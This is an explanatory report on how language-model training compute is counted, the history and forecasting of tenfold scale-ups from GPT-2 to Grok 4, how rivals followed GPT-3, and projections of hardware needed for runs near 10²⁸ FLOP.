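# How AI developers anticipate and respond to tenfold increases in language-model scale

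## What is a tenfold increase in scale, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. It generally predicts better the more arithmetic its developer uses to train it, and much of the progress since 2019 has come from using more. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train in 2019, and xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, half a million times as many. Part of this growth came in jumps. A jump of about ten times or more over the previous largest model is a *scale-up*. The developer has to commit the money before it knows what the new model will be able to do, its rivals have to decide whether to follow, and forecasters and regulators try to judge the result in advance.

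The usual measure of scale is *training compute*, the total number of operations in a model's final training run. Most developers no longer publish it, so many of the available figures are outsiders' estimates, some of them very rough.

### How the count works

Language models are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called *parameters*. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer splits a large dataset into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the network. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts and much else that helps predict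 what comes next.

The unit of compute is the *FLOP* (floating-point operation), one arithmetic operation on real numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, operations per second, which describes the speed of a chip. Training compute is a total. A short rule gives it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, which makes the prediction, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

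GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, makes a good worked case because OpenAI published both numbers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Other published figures agree. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ operations. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, gives 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day, an older unit, is 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day, so the total is about ten years of computing at that speed, or 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

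"Training tokens" here means tokens processed, including repeats. OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens and sampled the better sources more often, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but less than half of the filtered web text. The rule also ignores the part of the computation that depends on the context, the amount of text the network can process at once. GPT-3 has a context of 2,048 tokens, and by the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, that part is at most about 1.4 percent of its forward pass. With a context a hundred times longer, it would exceed the part that the rule counts, so the rule is more accurate for GPT-3 than for a model trained on very long documents.

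A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error in predicting text to its number of parameters, amount of training data or training compute. Under such a law, the error falls by a predictable proportion each time one of these grows by a given factor. The law doesn't predict which tasks a model will be able to do at a given level of error.

### Why parameter counts mislead

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 by its parameter count, which was ten times that of any earlier model of its type. Ten times the parameters does not necessarily require ten times the compute. Brown and colleagues compare a smaller GPT-3 model, with about 3 billion parameters, to the earlier RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million. The GPT-3 model is almost ten times larger, but both took about 50 petaFLOP/s-days to train because RoBERTa-Large processed far more text.

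Training compute depends on the product of model size and the amount of data, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model or use more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Their fit implied that ten times the compute should go to a model about five times larger, trained on less than twice the data. OpenAI built GPT-3 along these lines. Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommended a different allocation and tested it against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would be four times smaller and trained on four times as many tokens. The resulting 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher. Ranking the two by parameters would make Chinchilla look like a large step backward, although their training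 compute was nearly equal (5.5 × 10²³ and 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP).

Developers have since trained models on much more data relative to their size. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times the training compute of GPT-3, for a model less than a twentieth of its size. One attraction of a small model is that it takes less compute to run for as long as customers use it, because each token it reads or writes requires 2 FLOP per parameter.

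*Mixture-of-experts* models break the link between parameters and compute in another way, by using only some of their parameters on each token. Much of the network consists of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Trinity Large, also in the *UberWeb* list, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, and it was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The correct parameter count for the rule is 13 billion, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion would give 4 × 10²⁵, about thirty times too much, and Trinity Large would appear to have taken more compute than GPT-4.

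### What the figure includes

Training compute counts only the run that produces the finished model. It excludes the many smaller runs in which a developer first tries out designs and datasets, as well as *inference*, the work the finished model does to answer users. Together, these excluded uses take up most of the hardware. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing in AI, found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference on one side and research and training on the other. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of the research and training share in 2024 went to experiments.

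The size of a company's chip fleet is a poor guide to the scale of its models. Analysts measure fleets in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a seventeenfold rise. OpenAI could have used that capacity for one very large training run, for dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's, or for serving customers.

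In the final run, pretraining is followed by other stages, including a *reinforcement learning stage*, in which the model attempts problems and the training software rewards good answers or completed tasks. The compute for this stage is calculated differently because the model has to write the text it learns from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates it for a common method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. For each token, writing takes one forward pass (2 FLOP per parameter), comparison with a reference copy of the model takes another (2), and the update takes as much compute as ordinary training (6). The total is 10 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes, compared with 6 per token in pretraining.

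In 2023 it hardly mattered whether a compute figure included training after pretraining. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) left later training out of its FLOP counts because it was a small fraction of pretraining. Developers have since lengthened the reinforcement learning stage, so comparing an old model with a new one can mislead if one figure covers only pretraining and the other covers all training. Even Epoch AI's model database does not avoid this problem entirely. According to *Estimation*, the database's methods note, the main compute column holds total training compute, but a separate column holds "finetuning", and what counts as finetuning depends partly on the developer's own description.

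These are all counts of *raw* compute. *Effective compute* also accounts for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same prediction error with a third of the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that method counts as 3 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. The adjustment is large over several years. Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to greater scale, leaving about a third for everything else. A model that is "ten times bigger" in effective compute may therefore have used much less than ten times the arithmetic. Effective compute is also harder to check, because it depends on a judgment of how much computation each new method saves.

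### The main steps since GPT-2

When a developer publishes parameter and token counts, the rule is enough to estimate training compute. Otherwise, estimators mainly use one of two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the run achieved, typically 30 to 50 percent. The second infers compute from a model's test scores, based on how much compute other models needed to reach the same scores. When Epoch AI tried the second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of more than four for DeepSeek-V2.

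| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to previous row | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | about 10²¹ | – | Estimated |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | about 300 | Disclosed (parameters and tokens) |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | about 8 | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 8 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 2025 | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 22 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
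| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 1.1 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2026 | – | unknown | Undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | – | unknown | Undisclosed |

The GPT-2 figure of about 10²¹ FLOP is a round number based on *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, which equates 10²⁷ FLOP with a million GPT-2 training runs. A more exact value would require knowing how much text GPT-2 was trained on, and the estimate of that in *Inverse Scaling* relies on a comparison with GPT-3's data. But the ratio of 300 between GPT-3 and GPT-2 is large enough that GPT-3 would count as a scale-up even if the GPT-2 figure were well off.

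The estimate of GPT-4's training compute is less certain than its appearance in so many charts suggests. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations from secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration of the run. It labels the estimate "low-precision" in its list of large models, but uses GPT-4 as an example of its weakest category, "speculative", in its note on methods. Epoch AI considers a "confident" record accurate within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. Even between two "confident" figures, an apparent tenfold increase could in the extreme case be a ninetyfold increase or almost none.

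The ratios also depend on which models the table leaves out. Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, came between GPT-4 and Grok 3. Grok 3 used about nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which only just qualifies as a scale-up. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its estimate is one of the more reliable ones because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, spoke publicly about the hardware and training time.

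The evidence for Grok 4 is thinner. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew of Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up, and warned that xAI's statements are often vague. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak in the usual number format. At 30 to 50 percent of that speed, 246 million hours would give between 2.7 and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little under the figure in the table. That difference is well within the expected error, and so is the difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4, so the figures do not establish that Grok 4's training run was larger than Grok 3's.

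Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but this is probably out of date. The same summary lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data center, whereas Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, lists xAI's Colossus 2. *Trends in AI* also estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and at that rate a record from mid-2025 would not last long. Counting only known runs also favors companies that disclose details of their computing clusters. xAI did so, which allowed outsiders to estimate the compute used in its runs, while Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no compute estimate for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

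The same obstacle hinders estimates of training compute for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Their strong benchmark scores are not a reliable basis for an estimate, because models of this type reason at length before they answer and so owe part of their score to compute used during inference. For that reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1, an early reasoning model, from its benchmark scores. Better algorithms would also cause this method to overestimate training compute, because a recent model needs fewer operations to match an older one.

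## What did people expect after GPT-3, and what happened?

GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and the benefits of scale showed no sign of running out. This surprised most people, including Gwern. OpenAI was small for its industry, so richer companies had good reason to train much larger models if another large increase in scale would bring improvements as reliably as the last one.

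Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher who later joined Anthropic, made this argument in July 2020 and quantified it. He feared that the field was in an *overhang*, meaning that the money and hardware for a much larger model existed but nobody had yet used them to build one. Progress can then come suddenly once somebody notices. Jones expected GPT-3 to make the large companies notice and to trigger projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

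### What a hundredfold step would have cost

Jones started from an estimate that GPT-3's compute had cost $5 million, and guessed that salaries added another $10 million. The compute estimate was based on Nvidia V100 chips costing $10,000 each and running at 30 teraFLOP/s (30 × 10¹² operations per second). Sustaining one petaFLOP/s takes 33 chips, which cost about $333,000. Spread over a year of use, that is a little more than $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day. At that rate, GPT-3's 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days cost $3.6 million, which is reasonably close to $5 million for a rough calculation.

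Jones also estimated how low the cost of computing might fall. In his view, Nvidia's market power raised the price of data-center chips about tenfold, and the figure of 30 teraFLOP/s left out the V100's tensor cores, circuits that speed up the arithmetic of neural networks. A gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, cost about $1,000 and by his figures could reach 125 teraFLOP/s. Eight of these cards would supply a petaFLOP/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day over a year, which he rounded to $25. Jones strongly suspected that other bottlenecks made this price unachievable, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 sooner.

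| Size of run | At $1,000 per petaFLOP/s-day | At $25 per petaFLOP/s-day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones compared these costs with the budgets of the large companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. He put the total very roughly at $100 billion. Spending $1 billion on a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would take about 1 percent of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones thought was much further from market. He concluded that existing budgets could support a step of 100 to 1,000 times. The upper end was a stretch, because his price of $1 billion for a thousandfold model works out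 at about $275 per petaFLOP/s-day, which requires a good part of the possible savings.

Jones's slow figure for the V100, 30 teraFLOP/s, was probably more realistic than he thought, because large training runs sustain only a fraction of the 125 teraFLOP/s peak of the chip's tensor cores. Ben Cottier later estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $33 million, and that the total was $49 million including trial runs and experiments. A hundred times the cost of the final run is $1.2 billion, so Jones's claim that the companies could afford it still holds. If the cost of experiments had grown in proportion, the total would have been almost $5 billion, which it would have been much harder to persuade a board to approve.

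### What might have stopped it

Jones considered several possible limits besides money, and the supply of chips worried him. By his estimate, GPT-3 needed about 500 V100s for a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, so a run a hundred times larger would need a whole quarter's sales. If several companies tried this at once, they would exhaust the supply, and Nvidia could not raise production much within months.

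Networking was another possible obstacle, because the chips in a training run have to exchange their results constantly. Jones pointed out that connecting 500 chips is very different from connecting the 500,000 needed for a thousandfold increase. He thought engineers could probably design around the problem, though testing the designs might take longer than a few months.

Kaplan and colleagues had expected their scaling laws to break down somewhere around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute. Jones suspected that this limit came from the short passages of text in their experiments, and Gwern replied that the estimate was so vague that the break might come anywhere between 10,000 and a million petaFLOP/s-days. Google's PaLM later used about 29,000 petaFLOP/s-days and still improved clearly on GPT-3. By then, DeepMind's Chinchilla work had replaced the formula that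 Kaplan and colleagues had used to predict the breakdown.

Jones was less concerned about the supply of text. He assumed that data should grow with the square root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would need about 10 trillion tokens, and he noted that the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that. He also didn't expect running costs to be decisive. GPT-3 produced 500 pages of output per dollar, so a model a thousand times more expensive to run would write a page for $2, which is still cheap compared with a person.

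Jones took commoditization a little more seriously. Trained models have no protection comparable to a drug patent. If many companies trained similar models, competition would push profits toward zero, and a company that foresaw this would hesitate to spend $1 billion. He doubted this would matter while people still did so much work that a model might do instead.

These are all reasons a company that wanted a much larger model might fail to get one. Jones said little about the possibility that companies would not want one. He wrote that executives only had to stop thinking of language processing as a cute research topic and start thinking about profits.

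### Gwern's reply

Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the type of network that GPT-3 uses, and Google could easily have paid for a training run of GPT-3's size. One reader asked Jones why Google or DeepMind would not already have trained such a model privately. Gwern answered that, as far as he could tell, neither had, because neither believed in the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that simple networks become far more capable mainly by growing and training on more data.

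In Gwern's account, each organization had its own reason for its approach to scaling. Google Brain, Google's in-house research group, was too practical to spend heavily on speculation and preferred work that might soon reach a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, expected to reach general intelligence by reproducing the functions of the brain one module at a time. It had secure funding and no need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it bet on scale. Its rivals could easily afford to do the same, but Gwern thought they lacked the conviction to try until it was too late.

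Gwern was partly wrong about DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, later told Cottier that the lab had started scaling up language models for safety research soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the project "an organizational push". DeepMind began training Gopher in November 2020, four months after Gwern's reply. But Gopher took less than twice GPT-3's compute, far short of a hundredfold increase.

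Google fits the explanation better. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that laboratories like Google's clearly had the resources for a GPT-3 equivalent even before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether it would have been a priority. David Luan, roughly OpenAI's thirtieth employee, later led Google's work on large language models, according to the interview notes in Chartable's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. The automated digest in Summify's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3* reports that he instead blamed the way Google allocated resources internally, through a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace.

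These explanations are compatible, though they blame different things. If Luan is right, researchers at Google could have believed in scaling and still failed to gather enough computing power for one large run. But managers decide how to divide up a company's computers, and if Google's had been as convinced as OpenAI's, they would presumably have changed the rules. The digest provides little evidence to settle the matter.

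### What happened to the forecast

No company is known to have trained a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 within months, or even within two years. Google announced PaLM, the first model to come near a tenfold increase, in April 2022, 21 months after Jones wrote. It used about 8 times GPT-3's compute. OpenAI released GPT-4, the first to come near a hundredfold increase, in March 2023, 32 months after Jones wrote. It used an estimated 65 times GPT-3's compute. Jones was wrong about both the timing and the company, since OpenAI had also built GPT-3. Facebook, which he had named as a likely challenger, concentrated on copying GPT-3 at its original size.

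Some parameter counts reported in 2021 made the forecast look more accurate than it was. In January Google described Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters that used only a small part of them on each token. Later that year Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, said after talking to OpenAI that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. If GPT-4 had used that many parameters on every token, its estimated training compute would have been enough for only 35 billion tokens, about an eighth of what GPT-3 processed, and no developer would have trained so large a model on so few tokens after Chinchilla.

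Jones reviewed his forecast in the spring of 2021, nine months after making it. He called the original argument "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making his predictions more concrete. He now thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely within 18 months, which he considered the longest period that "months" could reasonably mean. He still saw a substantial chance that somebody would reveal a model ten times larger in that time.

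Jones identified his mistake as assuming that his reaction to GPT-3 was about average. The model had changed his views so much that he dropped everything to work on AI safety, but this reaction turned out to be extreme, even among people he would have expected to share it. He still believed that AI projects could run on vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled those budgets was much harder than he had thought. He added that he was not unhappy about this.

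His revised position is close to Gwern's, and both men think that only belief was lacking. That is convincing for a tenfold step, since Google had the means and PaLM shows that the engineering was possible, but less certain for a hundredfold one. A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Nvidia's A100, the successor to the V100, would have needed about 34,000 chips for three months, at the speed that the volunteer research group EleutherAI later achieved with them. Tsinghua University trained its 2022 model GLM-130B on 768. A company that was fully convinced in July 2020 would still have had to build and debug a cluster on a scale with little precedent, so the networking problem that Jones had set aside might have delayed it by a year or more.

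Most researchers were skeptical at first. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" because critics thought it absurd to train a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed over the next six months, as people saw what the model could write through OpenAI's API, which lets outside programmers use it. By mid-2022, he wrote, the same results seemed boringly obvious. Gwern is a partisan of scaling, but the sequence he describes helps explain why investment came later, once people trusted the trend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that the predictable gains from scale helped drive the rapid development of such models.

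### Who followed GPT-3

Even without a hundredfold step, many organizations responded to GPT-3 by training models of about its size. The fullest account is Ben Cottier's series *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which he completed for Rethink Priorities in late 2022. "Diffusion" here means the spread of models, code, data and know-how from one developer to others. Cottier studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, using published papers and conversations with some of the people who built them. He also surveyed every comparable model he could find up to September 2022.

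To count as "GPT-3-like", a model had to predict text, use all its parameters on each token, and be trained with at least 10²³ FLOP on roughly the amount of data that was optimal under the scaling laws. Cottier found 13 such models. The table shows the main followers, with his estimates of when each developer finished training and his judgments of quality.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | End of training | Public | Compared with GPT-3 |
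|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Chinese research institutions | 207 | about October 2020 | 2021 | Worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | about June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Better |
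| PaLM | Google | 540 | about November 2021 | April 2022 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 175 | January 2022 | May 2022 | Similar |

PanGu-alpha, a Chinese-language model, was the earliest and the weakest. It had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens, so its compute was about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's. Strictly, that is below Cottier's threshold. For HyperCLOVA, a Korean model from the internet company Naver, one database gives nearly the same compute as PanGu-alpha's, while the parameters and tokens in Naver's press release imply more than ten times as much. Cottier was only 50 percent confident that HyperCLOVA equaled GPT-3. He based that judgment on a press release and about half an hour of searching, so the evidence for this row of the table is much weaker than for Gopher and OPT-175B.

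The followers included Microsoft and Nvidia, which were among the richest companies in the industry. Microsoft had already supplied OpenAI's computers. They also included AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that had reportedly raised $34.5 million, so a run costing a few million dollars was a serious financial risk for it. Inspur and Baidu in China also trained models of about GPT-3's scale in 2021. In July 2020 Gwern had said that he would watch whether organizations beyond the usual large laboratories joined in. They did within about a year, but at GPT-3's scale, and in a later comment he maintained that others had imitated GPT-3 and caught up, but that no one had been willing to go far beyond it.

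According to Rethink Priorities, other developers took 7 months from GPT-3's publication to produce a better model, Gopher, and 23 months to produce a successful, deliberate copy, OPT-175B. The copy came later mainly because few developers wanted one. Most of those with enough money preferred to design their own model, perhaps in their own language. The only other group Cottier found that explicitly aimed to replicate GPT-3 was EleutherAI, which had almost no money and got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model.

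### What it took to catch up

A copy was much cheaper than the original. Cottier compared the two projects as follows, with 90 percent intervals for the costs.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
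| Project duration | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost of the final run fell sevenfold mostly because chips improved. OpenAI used V100s, while Meta used A100s, which rented for a similar price but have two and a half times the peak speed and more than twice the memory.

Cottier also estimated how far skill can replace money, with a simple formula:

compute budget = K × training compute × rental price per operation × D ÷ U

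K is the ratio of the project's total compute to the compute in the final run. D is the price the developer pays, as a fraction of the list price. U is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. At Google Cloud's list price, GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations cost about $820,000 on A100s running at peak speed. A leading laboratory might need only as much compute for experiments as for the final run (K = 2), own its chips (D = 0.3) and reach half their peak speed (U = 0.5), which gives about $1 million. A less experienced team might need four times as much compute for experiments as for the final run (K = 5), rent chips at a discount (D = 0.63) and reach 30 percent of their peak speed (U = 0.3), which gives $8.6 million.

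Allowing for uncertainty, Cottier concluded that a top laboratory could have produced a GPT-3 equivalent by May 2022 for about $2 million. Four people who had two years' combined experience with models of more than a billion parameters could have done it for about $10 million. He was 70 percent confident in these conclusions. The formula treats skill as a simple multiplier, and he acknowledged that it leaves out time, recruitment and the difficulty of setting up an organization.

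After the Chinchilla results of March 2022, developers trying to match GPT-3 could also use fewer operations. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3's prediction error with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original compute, though it might not match GPT-3's performance on each task. It would also be much easier to train because it would be spread over fewer chips.

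### What slowed the followers and what helped them

Cottier thought the largest obstacle for followers was access to compute, followed by expertise. He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model in the first two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one. About 40 percent of the people on a typical team worked on infrastructure, which meant splitting a model across many chips and keeping them all in use. Few people outside the large laboratories had done this before.

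Outsiders overcame these obstacles mostly with other people's resources. CoreWeave, a young cloud company, lent EleutherAI its chips for free to test them and learn what customers would need. French research agencies provided about €3 million of computing for BLOOM, a model that an international group of researchers built in 2022 with the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had not published the tools it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia released a free substitute, Megatron-LM, which Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the BLOOM team all used. Cottier called this kind of process a *diffusion cascade*, in which each follower publishes some missing piece and the next one has less to work out.

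Google took 18 months to train a model better than GPT-3, a delay that a shortage of compute cannot explain. Cottier, like Gwern before him, attributed it to a lack of interest in scaling. In his account, DeepMind and Google always had the means to surpass GPT-3, and how long each took reflects how much it focused on scale. Poorer organizations needed chips and engineers, which made GPT-3 expensive to copy even once they knew it was worth copying.

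Publicity influences how quickly rivals move. OpenAI's staff deliberately wrote the GPT-3 paper in an unexciting way and gave plenty of space to the model's weaknesses. Interest surged after API users filled social media with striking examples. Cottier's best guess was that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the publicity or of inside information. A reader raised a similar worry in 2020, objecting that Gwern's reply to Jones amounted to a persuasive case for other research groups to compete with OpenAI. Another participant answered that technology executives hardly needed help to ask why a competitor had something their own company lacked.

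Cottier also estimated how much earlier GPT-3 was published than experts would have expected. He took a weighted average of three guesses: 25 months, from the average trend in training compute; 2 months, from the upper edge of the same trend; and 12 months, from a remark by a researcher at a safety laboratory. The result was 11 months, but other weights could put it anywhere between 2 and 25, so the estimate shows little more than that GPT-3 was early.

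### How secrecy distorts the lag

Outsiders usually measure a *lag*, the time a rival takes to match another developer's model, by publication dates, which can overstate it. DeepMind passed GPT-3 with Gopher, which it trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Training ended 7 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but DeepMind did not disclose Gopher until December 2021, so the lag measured by publication dates was 19 months.

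OpenAI had waited too. Cottier's best guess is that it finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper. From one completed model to the other, the gap is then 14 months. These dates fit a simple relation:

published lag = real lag + follower's delay − leader's delay

For Gopher and GPT-3 this gives a published lag of 14 + 12 − 7 = 19 months. Secrecy makes the published lag longer than the real one if the follower keeps quiet for longer than the leader did, and shorter if the leader keeps quiet for longer. The 7 months between OpenAI's paper and the end of Gopher's training instead measure how quickly DeepMind responded to public news. That measure is uncertain because DeepMind was already scaling up and may have heard about GPT-3 before the paper.

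Some of the delay was secrecy, but a laboratory also needs time to test a model and write the paper. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months earlier. Both apparently held back partly to understand the possible harms before others had access to such models. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper for this kind of reason, but thought that a few months hardly counted.

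Cottier's count of 13 models is a minimum, because developers may not disclose every model they build. He thought it plausible that intelligence agencies had built others, though he knew of none. Whether a forecast succeeds can also depend on whether a model is dated from when it was built or when it was announced. The eighteen months from Jones's original argument ended in January 2022. If PaLM's eightfold increase is close enough to tenfold, the model Jones still hoped or feared to see had probably existed since November 2021, but Google did not reveal it until April 2022.

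## How soon could the next tenfold increase arrive?

Jones worked mainly from what companies could afford. A forecaster in late 2026 can also extend the growth of the past six years. If training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

years to a tenfold increase = ln 10 ÷ ln *g*

At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI estimates, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of 4 to 6 times a year gives a range of 15 to 20 months. The projections in the table start from Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025.

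| Growth per year | Time for a tenfold increase | Ten times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁷ FLOP) | 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 17 months | end of 2026 | spring 2027 |
| 4 times | 20 months | early 2027 | autumn 2027 |
| 2.5 times | 30 months | start of 2028 | autumn 2028 |

The last row uses the yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips. That growth rate would apply if training runs could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

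A developer may already have taken the next tenfold step without announcing it. Past growth was uneven, with a pause in pretraining in 2025. Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4 to 5 times a year for future growth, adjusted for bottlenecks and speed-ups.

### Where the growth came from

A developer can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Epoch AI found that, from 2018 on, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of training runs by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Multiplying the three factors gives annual growth in training compute of 3.65 times, a little below the 4.17 times that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack a figure for one or more of the factors.

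Run length can't keep growing for many more years. Without it, the other two factors increase training compute 2.4 times a year, so a tenfold increase takes 32 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also puts growth in the computing power behind frontier runs at 2.4 times a year. The world's stock of Nvidia chips was growing at a similar rate, 2.3 times a year. Developers can increase computing power for training faster than the stock grows only by devoting a larger share of the chips to training.

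### What a run of 10²⁸ operations requires

The calculation that outsiders use to estimate past runs from their hardware also works for a planned one. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nesov (2025), in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, gives the peak speed of one two-part Blackwell package as 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed (its utilization), 90 days of training give

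100,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about one and a half times Grok 4. The 100,000 packages are equal to 250,000 H100s.

Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP takes 13 times as much compute. Raising utilization from 40 to 50 percent would add only a quarter. Training on 8-bit numbers doubles the peak speed, at some risk to accuracy. The rest has to come from more chips or more time. The table shows how many Blackwell packages the run needs, with H100-equivalents in brackets. The second row is for a run of 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the longest worthwhile length.

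| Length of run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.3 million (3.2 million) | 640,000 (1.6 million) |
| 8.6 months | 440,000 (1.1 million) | 220,000 (550,000) |

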